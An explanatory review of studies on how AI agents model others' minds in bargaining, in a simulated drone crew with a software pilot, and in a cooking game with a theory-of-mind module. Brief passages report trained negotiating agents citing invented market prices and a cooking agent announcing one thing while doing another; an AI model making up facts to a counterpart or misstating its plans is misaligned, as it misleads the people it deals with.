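In 2026 several groups tested how well language models bargain. The models in the four experiments below negotiated with other software, so the results don't directly measure how well a model would negotiate with a person.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, built 40 scenarios, each an employment offer or a supplier contract with five issues. Two issues allowed a trade, one set the two sides in direct conflict, one was compatible, meaning both sides wanted the same outcome, and one hardly mattered. Each issue had five levels, making 3,125 possible packages, and the researchers scored every package for both sides. Agents from two model families, which the paper does not name, ran each scenario four times, swapping roles and varying whether they had to be honest about their priorities or could misrepresent them.

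The agents reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations, after an average of about six turns. Only one of those deals was Pareto optimal, meaning no other package would have made one side better off without hurting the other. The average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available, and 76.6% of deals missed the best outcome on the compatible issue. Agents told to be truthful still lost 19.5%, so dishonesty was not the main problem.

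Li and colleagues compared the agents' results with a random choice among the packages that both sides would have accepted. A random choice would lose 24.1% of the joint value, and the agents did a little better than that. But on the compatible issue, where the two sides had nothing to argue about, a random choice would be right 24.8% of the time, while the agents were right 23.4% of the time after six turns of discussion.

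People seem to miss compatible issues less often than this. If 39% of Thompson's pairs missed at least one of two compatible issues, they missed each issue between 20% and 39% of the time on average. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

### The same transcript, read by someone with different interests

To find out what the agents believed about each other, Li and colleagues froze all the transcripts and asked a language model to read each one from either side's position and report the other side's priorities. They ran nine versions of this test, changing one thing at a time, for a total of 2,880 probes.

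In the plain version, the reader took the place of one negotiator, with that negotiator's table of points. It named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the compatible issue as compatible only 36.9% of the time. Its estimate of the other side's walk-away value, the lowest score that side would accept, was off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

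The most revealing probes changed only the reader's own stake, making it an outsider with an interest in similar deals. Its private table gave each issue the same weight as the table of the negotiator it was judging in one version, and reversed those weights in another. The reader named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when the weights matched and 51.6% when they were reversed. The transcript was identical in both versions, so a reader relying on the evidence would have given the same answer each time.

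This bias resembles that of the baker who fills in the café's table by copying the bakery's, but it is not a complete failure to infer. A reader that always assumed others shared its priorities would have scored 100% with the matching table and 0% with the reversed one. The actual gap of 15 points is about what one would expect from a reader that copied its own top priority 15% of the time and otherwise inferred the answer from the transcript with about 61% accuracy.

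The negotiator's tone and seniority mattered less. The reader correctly identified the negotiator's top priority 52.5% of the time when the messages were rewritten in an assertive tone, compared with 47.2% for an accommodating tone. Calling the negotiator senior or junior made no difference to that score, although the reader expected a senior negotiator to hold out for about one point more.

The last probe tested second-order beliefs. The reader took the place of one negotiator and had to say what the other believed the first one's top priority was. Its answers matched the other negotiator's reported beliefs 72.5% of the time, even though those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. The reader therefore often identified what the other negotiator believed even when that belief was wrong.

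Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than they track the participants' mental states. That may be right, but a single model answered all the probes for both sides. The 72.5% therefore partly measures how well one model predicts its own reading of a transcript, which should be easier than predicting another reader's.

Judging the other side accurately also made little difference to the joint value of the deal. When the researchers split the negotiations by how accurately the negotiators had judged each other, the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The difference was larger on the compatible issue, which 26.7% of the more accurate half got right, compared with 18.8% of the less accurate half. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the deal, so the answers may not reflect what guided the offers.

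### Telling the seller what the buyer wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the other side's priorities leads to better deals. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials, and the researchers scored each side's result from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

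| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained. The fall in the seller's own score is small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that the seller benefited from knowing more. The sellers did not ignore the list. In the written reasoning that the model produces before each message, informed agents stated the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly.

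The sellers then tended to use the information to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, without asking for anything in return, while buyers were more likely to hold back on what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the item. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

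Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down, before every offer, one thing it would give and one thing it wanted back. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, this raised the share of negotiations without a deal from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to the best available. Two sensible trades can still interfere with each other, for example when one agent offers a trade and the other replies with a different one instead of building on it.

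Still, the pair as a whole did slightly better with more information, and best when both sides had it. Information can therefore improve the joint outcome even when the negotiator who has it fails to exploit it.

### Stronger models and a single price

Qwen3-235B is an old model by now, and stronger ones may make better use of what they know. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 1,800 negotiations each. Each model haggled over a single price with a simulated counterpart whose limit, urgency and attitude the researchers had set in advance, and reported its beliefs about all three as it negotiated.

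All the models except the much older GPT-4o-mini nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but some got better prices than others. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and captured 60% of the available gain, while Claude Opus 4.6, whose beliefs were slightly less accurate, captured 69%, the most of any model. The leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds of bargaining, and in some cases they became less accurate.

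The researchers also tried helping the models, either by giving them the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, based on everything that had happened so far, or by telling them the traits outright. The probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-perfect strategy, while the traits themselves closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of help.

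So at least some newer models can benefit from knowing about the other side, if they know it for certain. A price limit is also easier to use than a list of priorities, because the agent only has to make an offer just within the limit and doesn't have to plan an exchange. When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how well models take value from a counterpart, which is a different skill from finding common interests.

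### Evidence that training helps

The best evidence that theory of mind can improve an AI system's bargaining comes from Microsoft Research. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe SocialRL, a method for training small models to negotiate on a user's behalf. They started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and had it first infer what the other side wants, then choose a move, then predict how the other side will react.

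Just telling the model to do this made it worse. The researchers then trained one version on the moves in example negotiations written by GPT-5.2, and another on both the moves and the reasoning about the other side. The scores measure how well the model did for itself, from 0 to 1.

| Game | Untrained | Told to reason | Trained on moves | Trained on moves and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
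| Dividing camping supplies | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Price of a second-hand item | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job contract | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Training on the reasoning beat training on moves alone in every game, which is evidence against any general claim that theory of mind is useless to a language model that bargains. But more than half of the average improvement comes from the second-hand sale, where the two sides bargain only over price and, within the bargaining range, anything one side gains is lost by the other. The improvement was between 0.016 and 0.040 in the three games where the two sides could find a good trade. Some of that may also have come at the other side's expense, because the table does not show how the other side did.

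Hua and colleagues also looked at which part of the reasoning mattered. The untrained model inferred the other side's preferences fairly well, with about 62% accuracy, but predicted its next action correctly only 54% of the time. Training raised accuracy on actions by about 30 percentage points. Across the trained versions, models that predicted actions better also negotiated better, whereas accuracy about preferences made little difference. This fits the car sales, in which the sellers knew what the buyers wanted but made poor use of it. It is less useful for the baker to know that B wants to pay late than to predict that B will accept late delivery if the baker concedes late payment.

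### What one side can do with what it knows

In the bread contract, only one side needs to know both tables. A proposes late delivery, payment at the end of the month and a one-year contract. B sees from its own table that this is worth 600 points instead of 350, and accepts. B does not have to know why A dislikes early mornings, or even that A also wanted a one-year contract. A negotiator only has to judge the offer, while two people carrying a sofa each have to keep predicting what the other will do next.

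But A could use the same knowledge to deceive B. Suppose A pretends to want a short contract, then agrees to a year on condition that B pays after two weeks instead of at the end of the month. A gets 400 + 50 + 200 = 650 points and B gets 0 + 200 + 200 = 400. B has done better than by meeting halfway and may be pleased to have won the argument about the contract, but has given up 200 points for something A wanted anyway. The trick depends on A inferring B's interests correctly and B failing to infer A's, so better theory of mind on one side makes it easier.

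People who work together can usually share what they know without being punished for it. Negotiators need a reason to share, because some disclosures help them and others can be used against them. If B says that the payment date matters more than the delivery time, A can propose the trade that gives them both more. If B also says that it would settle for 350 points, A can push the payment date forward until B has exactly 350 and A has 662.5. Bazerman recommends that negotiators who do not trust each other start by disclosing a little about the trades they are willing to make, since the other side will often do the same.

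An AI system that bargains for someone has to learn this difference. When Hua and colleagues had their untrained model buy second-hand goods, it mentioned its target price in 52.7% of its messages. After training on example negotiations, that fell to 1.0%, which is what a buyer would want. But references to market prices rose from 3.7% of messages to 29.6%, and some of them were invented, because the game contained no market prices. An agent that reveals little serves its user well when price is the only issue, but in the bread contract, an agent that hid everything would probably earn 350 points.

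Hinting is also risky. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators overestimate how easily others can read them. This was true of people who tried to hide their preferences and of experienced negotiators who tried to convey theirs. A café owner who mentions slow months may believe that the baker now understands the owner's concern about the payment date, but it would be safer to state it directly.

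Negotiators can also learn about each other without asking anyone to confess anything. Bazerman suggests making several offers at once, all equally good for oneself, and watching how the other side responds. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, study offers that cover several issues at once as a route to joint gains when trust is low. Suppose A makes these three offers, each worth 500 points to A:

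| Delivery | Payment | Contract | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | End of month | Six months | 500 |
| Three-quarters of the way to late | On delivery | Six months | 125 |
| Three-quarters of the way to late | End of month | One year | 625 |

If the pie were fixed, as A first imagined, all three would be worth 200 points to B, and B would not care which one A chose. When B rejects the second and asks for the third, A learns that something in its picture of B is wrong. A learns this without seeing B's numbers or having to trust what B says about its motives.

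The bakery and the café need a fuller shared mental model after they sign, because they then start working together. If the van breaks down in March, it will matter whether B knows why the delivery time was so important to A.

Two sides that settled too early can still improve the deal without showing each other their tables. Bazerman describes a proposal by Howard Raiffa in which a third party looks for a better agreement after the first is in place, and either side can veto it. If A and B had met halfway, a mediator who saw both tables could raise each of them from 350 points to 600. The procedure would not help B if they had already signed the contract that gave A 650 points and B 400. Every package that gives B more than 400 gives A less than 650, so A would veto it.

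## A drone crew with a software pilot

A negotiator can find the better deal without much help from the other side, but in a crew that has to act together minute by minute, each member holds facts that the others need in time to use them. In a project from 2011 to 2016, researchers in Arizona tested whether a computer program could serve as a member of such a crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the experiments, and *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) describes the main one.

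### Three seats

The crews flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator planned the route and knew the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer ran the camera. They could communicate only by text chat. For each photograph, the navigator first had to tell the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on an altitude and speed that suited the camera, and the photographer told the others when the picture was good so that they could move on.

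Thirty crews each flew five 40-minute missions and were meant to differ only in their pilot. Ten crews had a software pilot, and ten had a newcomer with the same short training as everyone else. In the other ten, an experimenter who knew the task flew the drone and followed a script, asking crewmates for information at the right moments near each target.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, perception and skill. The program had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It predates today's language models and could not handle the full range of ordinary chat, so the researchers gave its crewmates sample messages to follow.

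The instructions asked people to put everything about a waypoint into one message, because the program could easily apply a message to the wrong waypoint. Suppose the navigator announces that the next waypoint is SEL, and the photographer, still busy with a target called H-area, writes "Raise altitude above 3000". The program might treat this as a limit for SEL, and the navigator's next message, that there are no restrictions, would then make no sense.

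### A good pilot and a poor crewmate

A crew started each mission with 1,000 points and lost some for missed targets, slow photography and time spent with a warning or alarm showing. Cooke and colleagues also scored the pilot's flying and the crew's efficiency at each target, and two observers rated the crew's teamwork.

| Average score | Software pilot | Newcomer | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
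| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with the software pilot scored 44 points higher at the mission level than crews of newcomers, but that could be chance. Given the reported p-value of 0.18, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points in the newcomers' favour to about 110 in the software's. McNeese and colleagues conclude that crews with the software pilot performed as well as the newcomers, but the experiment did not establish that the two were equal.

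The software crews were clearly worse at the targets, where all three members have to exchange information quickly. A crew lost one efficiency point for every second it spent within range of a target, and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. The 46-point gap between the software crews and the newcomers therefore equals 46 extra seconds at every target, or an extra bad or missed photograph at almost one target in four.

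Some missions also included surprises, such as a new target. The experimenter's crews had about four times the newcomers' odds of dealing with a surprise, and about seven times the software crews' odds. The difference between the newcomers and the software crews could be due to chance.

In 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two seats, the software pilot had averaged a score of 889, better than human newcomers. With people in those seats, it averaged 608. Part of the drop came from four missions in which the program stopped interacting with its crewmates, even though they had written to it clearly and on time. The researchers filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates. The program could evidently fly when its partners' messages came in a form and order that its designers had planned for.

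### Pushing and pulling

Researchers who study this task distinguish pushing information (supplying it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). The pilot pushes information by writing "I am at 2,500 feet now" as the drone nears a target, while the photographer pulls it if they have to write "What is our altitude?"

Asking a teammate for information, or pulling it, is slower than receiving it unasked. In an earlier experiment on the same task, Cooke and colleagues found that recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message. A question and its answer involve two such waits, or about 21 seconds plus the typing. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) cites research on human teams showing that teams generally did better when members volunteered information, and that high-performing teams asked fewer questions and still got everything they needed.

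To count pushes and pulls, two experimenters tagged the crews' messages for eight kinds of behaviour, and their tags agreed well. Status updates, suggestions and plans for the next step count as pushes. Questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests count as pulls. These are the averages per mission for the behaviours on which the software crews stood out:

| Behaviour | Software pilot | Newcomer | Experimenter |
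|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The software crews asked the fewest questions. Across the first and last missions, they sent an average of about 2.6 status updates for every question, compared with 1.8 in the newcomers' crews and 1.7 in the experimenter's. These counts do not plainly show what Cooke and colleagues describe, which is that the software crews asked for information more than they volunteered it. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), who review this and two related experiments in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, repeat the description but also report that all-human crews did more of both.

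It is safer to conclude that the software crews exchanged less information and did not change with practice. The number of questions fell by almost half in the newcomers' crews, which suggests that people were learning what their crewmates needed. In the software crews, the number of questions stayed about the same and people repeated themselves more often, presumably because the first request had not worked. The sample messages may also have discouraged casual updates.

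The best crews asked the most questions, partly because the experimenter's script consisted of questions. So well-timed pulling did no obvious harm, and it may have taught the others what to send. Demir and colleagues call this entrainment, meaning that one member gradually changes how the rest of the crew communicates. But the experimenter was also a better pilot, so the questions cannot fully explain those crews' success.

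Pushing information is also an imperfect measure of anticipation. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) treats the two as nearly the same thing, describing team members as anticipating each other's needs by pushing information. But a pilot who reports the altitude every ten seconds pushes a lot of information without anticipating what the others need.

### Why competence was not enough

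A pilot only has to know the altitude to answer a question about it. To send the altitude without being asked, and at a useful moment, the pilot also has to know that the photographer needs it and does not have it yet, and that the drone will reach the target in half a minute, none of which is part of flying.

According to Demir and colleagues, the program could communicate and had a representation of its own needs, but it lacked a timely representation of its crewmates' needs. Its designers had built it to judge when a message was necessary, but it had so little information about its crewmates' tasks and the crew's overall task that it could not reliably tell when a crewmate needed one.

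Closing much of this gap would not require a sophisticated theory of mind. For routine work, a fixed list would be enough, with entries such as "give the photographer the altitude before every target." Theory of mind becomes useful in situations the list doesn't cover, such as when the photographer's display fails and they need a fact that is normally on the screen.

Demir and colleagues describe a later experiment that tested how 20 crews handled such failures over ten missions. An experimenter played the software pilot, imitating its limited vocabulary. Sometimes a display lost information, and sometimes the "software" misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what came next. As the missions went on, the crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures.

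### Team cognition as something a team does

In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) argue more broadly that team cognition is an activity, that researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. The usual approach is to compare what each member knows. On their view, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer who know everything between them still fail to think as a team if they do not tell each other in time.

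One of their measures uses only the timing of messages. For each target, let *I* be the time when the navigator gives the information, *N* the time when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* the time when the photographer reports a good picture. The coordination score is

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*).

If these happen at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, the score is 90/30 = 3. If the navigator's information comes only at 75 seconds, the score is 15/30 = 0.5. A score below 1 means the pilot and photographer began negotiating before the navigator told the crew about the target.

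The researchers also measured how much communication patterns repeated over a whole mission. They divided each mission into minutes, recorded who had sent a message in each, and calculated how much of the recurring activity came in repeated sequences. The result can range from 0%, when no sequence repeats, to 100%, when repetition is perfect. Of three example crews that Demir and colleagues show, the one with the software pilot scored 52%, the one with a newcomer 34% and the one with the experimenter 47%. They conclude that a crew does best when its communication is neither rigid nor erratic.

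The idea is plausible, but the examples are weak evidence for it. The three percentages are close together, and each describes a single crew. Some of the software crew's regularity also came from a period when nobody wrote anything, which is hard to count as coordination.

Stronger support comes from an experiment with 20 all-human crews. After the first and fifth missions, Cooke and colleagues had the members rate how closely task concepts such as altitude, zoom and fuel were related, then used Pathfinder to compare the resulting networks. Neither the similarity of crewmates' networks nor their accuracy changed significantly, even though the average score rose from 174 to 268 and the teamwork rating from 1.7 to 3.1 over the same missions.

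However, the crews had an hour and a half of training and a full mission before the first ratings, so they may already have learned most of the concepts. The researchers also had to drop some pairs because of a mistake in the list. More importantly, the list covered how the equipment and the task work. A crew member could understand the link between altitude and zoom without knowing when the photographer needs to hear the altitude. The researchers also tried to measure knowledge of teamwork, but problems with the data kept them from reporting it.

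### What shared mental models could still explain

A defender of shared mental models can reply that pushing information depends on knowledge. A pilot who sends the altitude unprompted must have some understanding of the photographer's job, and the theory calls this understanding a team model. Communication would then be the visible result of shared knowledge as well as the way people acquire it. Lyons and colleagues describe teams building shared mental models by communicating and then using them to interpret what happens next.

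In the flight-simulator study by Mathieu and colleagues, teams with more similar models had better teamwork, which was associated with better performance. This fits the reply, but it also fits a moderate version of the interactive theory, in which interaction is more directly linked to performance than knowledge is. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether interaction or knowledge should be called "team cognition". *Team cognition at a crossroad* (2021), a review that tries to bring together ten separate concepts in the field, criticizes a "surprising and ironic lack of shared cognition" about the subject.

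In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) take a position between the two. They argue that people and AI agents need to represent each other's goals, beliefs and skills, and to interact in ways that align their goals and beliefs as these change. They add that making individual agents more capable does not guarantee that several of them will get better at solving problems together. The software pilot's fall from 889 points to 608 illustrates this.

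An experiment could separate the two theories better than another correlation would. Software makes this easier, because a designer can change what a teammate knows without changing when it speaks, or the reverse. Suppose three groups of crews each get a different version of the pilot:

| Version | Has a model of crewmates' needs | Sends messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | On a fixed schedule copied from good crews |
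| B | Yes | Only when asked |
| C | Yes | When the model indicates a need |

If performance depends mainly on the pattern of interaction, A should do about as well as C on routine missions, and B should do badly despite its knowledge. A surprise target would test whether knowledge matters too. A would keep sending the altitude on schedule while the photographer waited for something else, so C should do better. If A handled surprises as well as C, that would be strong evidence against shared-mental-model theory.

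The main experiment produced some of the data needed for a simpler test. Researchers could check whether the similarity of crewmates' models predicts a crew's score after controlling for communication, and whether communication predicts the score among crews with equally similar models. Cooke and colleagues collected knowledge measures from the 30 crews but did not include them in their report.

### When the work itself changes

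The drone crews' targets changed, but their roles and goal stayed the same all day. In the longer projects that Lindley and colleagues study, the goal itself may shift. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on. They describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared basis, acts on it, drifts apart and has to rebuild it.

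The examples come from three workplaces. In a scientific team, an AI agent asked people structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Three colleagues each gave a different answer to one question, and could then resolve the disagreement. A machine-learning team had no such routine between meetings. Its members believed they had the same objective, but their ideas of what would count as success differed subtly, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. AI agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

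In the third workplace, their own, the researchers stored goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts where people and agents could read them. The agents consulted the written goals first, but the team's thinking had often changed in conversation. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and still work towards an outdated goal.

Constant checking would be exhausting, so Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating it on "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a goal or plan that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. A handover is a typical case. The proposal is sensible, but it is based on interviews, observation and the researchers' own experience, and they have not yet tested whether it improves a team's work.

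### Keeping a common record

A designer can have the machines keep an explicit record of the task instead of relying on teammates to tell each other what they need to know. Scheutz and colleagues' framework for robots works this way. Lindley and colleagues credit such systems with making shared models concrete and checkable, but note that researchers have often developed the systems for specific tasks in controlled settings, with known teams whose members all work at the same time.

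Even a simple record would have helped the software pilot. It could have had one row per waypoint, with the altitude limit, the agreed altitude, the status of the photograph, and the crew members who need each fact. "Raise altitude above 3000" would go in the row for H-area, so the program could not mistakenly apply it to SEL. When the agreed altitude changed, the program could look up who needed to know and message them without waiting to be asked.

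*Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a more ambitious record called Goal Terrain, a representation of goals and progress that both people and agents can query. The paper outlines how researchers might test the idea but reports no test. Lindley and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Seo and colleagues, whose software inferred from people's actions in simulated healthcare scenarios that their mental models had diverged. Such software could catch a disagreement nobody had written down, but it needs a detailed model of the task and of each teammate's behavior.

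People seem to like such help. In a survey about imaginary human-AI teams, *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* found that supporting the team's memory and its awareness of the situation had the strongest effect on how much team cognition people perceived, but much of that effect depended on how they felt about the AI as a teammate.

Those feelings can be misleading. In the experiment with 20 all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues told half the crews that their pilot was a computer. The navigators and photographers in those crews rated the pilot more highly and were keener to work with it again. Yet their crews scored 256 on average, compared with 259 for the others, and a later analysis found that they planned less and were less efficient at the targets. The deception may not have fully worked, since 90% of them said afterwards that they had suspected a human, although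 the question was a leading one.

A common record can also spread an error to everyone who relies on it. In the last mission of the experiment with scripted failures, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a site known to be a threat while reporting a different location. Crews dealt with this poorly. If the pilot had also entered the drone's position in a shared record, all three members would have agreed about where the drone was, and the navigator would have had one less reason to check.

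## A cooking game with and without a theory-of-mind module

The software pilot flew well but did not work out in time what its crewmates needed. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared how teams performed when a software cook's module for inferring what its human partner was trying to do was on and when it was off. This was one of the first detailed tests of this kind to use real people and a working language model. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far behind current ones.

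### Burgers against the clock

A person and the agent played a version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Each controlled a chef in a narrow aisle that ran around a central counter. They used bread, beef and lettuce to make three kinds of burger, which were worth 15, 20 or 25 points. They lost 10 points for serving the wrong thing or letting an order expire, and beef left too long in the pan started a fire. A game lasted 500 time-steps, which is about two minutes if it ran at the speed the same lab gives for a later version.

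Each player could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was carrying, but not what the other planned to do. The recipes shared ingredients, so a player who picked up lettuce could be making either of two burgers. A partner who guessed wrong might start the same burger while another order ran out of time.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people and kept valid data from 68. Each person played three games with each version of the agent, knowing only that there were two agents of different colours. The researchers also split people into four groups according to who could send messages: both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither. People chose from 11 ready-made messages, such as a request for bread, while the agent could write any message under ten words.

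### From a history of moves to a belief

The agent turned what it observed into behaviour as follows:

1. The program logs the state of the kitchen, both players' moves, any messages and the points scored.
2. Every 75 time-steps, GPT-4o mini reads the log and its own previous belief about the person, then writes a new belief in under 100 words. The prompt asks which orders the person goes for, which jobs they do first, and how the agent should adjust.
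3. GPT-4o mini also uses the log and the belief to revise a set of written guidelines for the agent's own play.
4. Every 25 time-steps, it reads the recent log and the latest belief and can issue a short instruction in code, such as to put out any fire or to make a beef burger next.
5. A program with fixed rules carries out the instruction. If there is none, it works on the order with the least time left.

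The agent follows fixed rules because the language model is too slow to choose every action. With the theory-of-mind module off, the agent skips the second step and does everything else without a belief about the person.

At this pace the model can form only six beliefs in a game, the first after 15% of the time has passed. These "beliefs" are also fairly simple descriptions of the person's habits. Since both players see the same kitchen, the module rarely has to infer that someone is mistaken, as a child does in the Sally-Anne test.

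In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model wrote that the person favoured urgent orders and liked to prepare ingredients first, particularly bread. It advised the agent to focus on urgent orders and ingredients as well. But the agent's fixed rules already put urgent orders first, and if one cook is fetching bread, having the other fetch it too doesn't help much. So the belief about the person could have been accurate without making the agent more useful.

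### A gain with software and none with people

Zhang and colleagues first paired the agent with a software partner that followed fixed rules. The average score was 136 over ten games with the module and 115.5 over ten games without it. They call this conclusive, but scores varied so much from game to game (standard deviations of 26 and 30) that a difference this large would turn up about 12% of the time even if the module did nothing.

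With people, the researchers compared each person's best score out of three games with each version:

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.22 | 180.83 |
| Only the person | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Only the agent | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |

The module made no significant difference in any group. Across all 68 people, the average was 171.5 without it and 171.3 with it. The agent behaved slightly differently with the module, and its share of the essential burger-making steps rose by two percentage points.

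### Why the module did not raise scores

The small sample is only part of the explanation. With about 17 people in a group, the study could easily miss a real difference of 15 points. Across all 68 people, however, the margin of error is at most about nine points either way, even if a person's scores with the two agents were unrelated. A benefit of 20 points, like the one in the software test, is therefore unlikely, but a benefit of five points is still possible.

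Using best scores may also have hidden some of the module's effect. Zhang and colleagues chose them to limit the influence of unusually bad games while people were still learning. But if the module mainly prevents bad games, for example by keeping both cooks from working on the same order, it would raise people's average score more than their best one. The researchers write that it reduced failures of cooperation, but they give no figures. The software test used averages, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

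Perhaps people adapted to the agent. When the agent's partner follows fixed rules, only the agent can adjust, but a person who sees the agent heading for the beef can start on the lettuce. Participants said they watched the agent and changed their own behaviour to fit, which would help the team about equally with either version of the agent.

The cooks could also learn a lot from the kitchen itself. When they saw chopped lettuce on the counter, both could tell that nobody needed to chop more, whatever they believed about each other. The AI could respond to the lettuce using its fixed rules, without a theory-of-mind module. Theory of mind should matter more when partners cannot see each other's work.

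Messages seem to have hindered people more than they helped. People cooked with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to send a message, and most sent fewer than one per game. They said that sending messages slowed them down and that the agent's messages were hard to follow while cooking. Those who read them could avoid jobs the agent had already claimed, but some noticed it announcing one thing and doing another.

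The group with two-way messaging scored lowest, averaging 164 across both versions of the agent, compared with 179 for the group without messages. Zhang and colleagues report a significant effect of messaging, but this gap is borderline, at about two standard errors. Time spent on messages cannot fully explain the pattern. When only the person could send messages, hardly anyone did, but that group still scored seven points below the group without messages. Messaging also cannot explain why the module failed to help, because the module made no significant difference in the group without messages either.

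### Later kitchens

Several of the same researchers ran a similar comparison in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), again with GPT-4o mini and 68 valid participants. The study used two kitchens, and each person played with four agents, including one with a theory-of-mind module and an otherwise identical one without it. The average score was 111.5 with the module and 103.2 without it in one kitchen, and 160.6 with it and 152.0 without it in the other. The researchers call this a significant improvement. But the standard errors were between five and eight points, so both differences could be chance, although they point the same way.

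In the second kitchen, people ranked the agent without the module higher, both as a cooperator and as a partner they would choose, even though they scored slightly lower with it. That agent did a slightly larger share of the work, and the researchers suggest that people like partners who work more.

They also tested 17 language models with rule-following software partners. The module helped ten models and hurt seven, and the average score rose only from 44.2 to 46.6. GPT-4o mini gained three points, far fewer than the 20 in the 2024 test. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained 18, but OpenAI's o3-mini lost 11 when set to reason at length. So the module's benefit is uncertain even with software partners, and models that reason more do not reliably benefit more.

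Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) report a much larger benefit in *DPMT*. In their agent, GPT-4o slowly inferred what the partner knew, how they liked to work and what they intended, while a smaller Llama model quickly chose the actions. When a person followed a fixed strategy, the team averaged 121 points with the theory-of-mind module and 44 without it on one map, and 104 with it and 9 without it on another. The pattern was similar when 30 people played in their own way. On the first map, they rated the version with the module 4.07 out of 5 and the version without it 2.20.

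Theory of mind probably contributed less than these numbers suggest. The module was the whole slow system, so removing it seems to have left a small model running the kitchen alone. The reduced agent repeated tasks, blocked the way and burned dishes. A better comparison is with an earlier agent that also combined two language models. In the fixed-strategy games, it scored 99, 60 and 87 on the three maps, against 121, 101 and 104 for the new agent. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier agent was designed to take commands from its partner and received none here.

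Theory of mind can also go wrong when both partners use it. If two cooks meet in a narrow aisle and each predicts the other's next step, both may move aside and then both move back. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that tries to avoid such mismatches by estimating how many levels deep its partner is reasoning. With two kinds of software partner in Overcooked, the agent put between 55% and 93% of the weight on the possibility that the partner was not modelling it at all. People would probably be harder to classify, since they think about their partners and may change how they do so during a game.

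The experiments with people all used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. A current model might write more useful beliefs, and a faster one could update them more than six times in a game.

### Feeling understood

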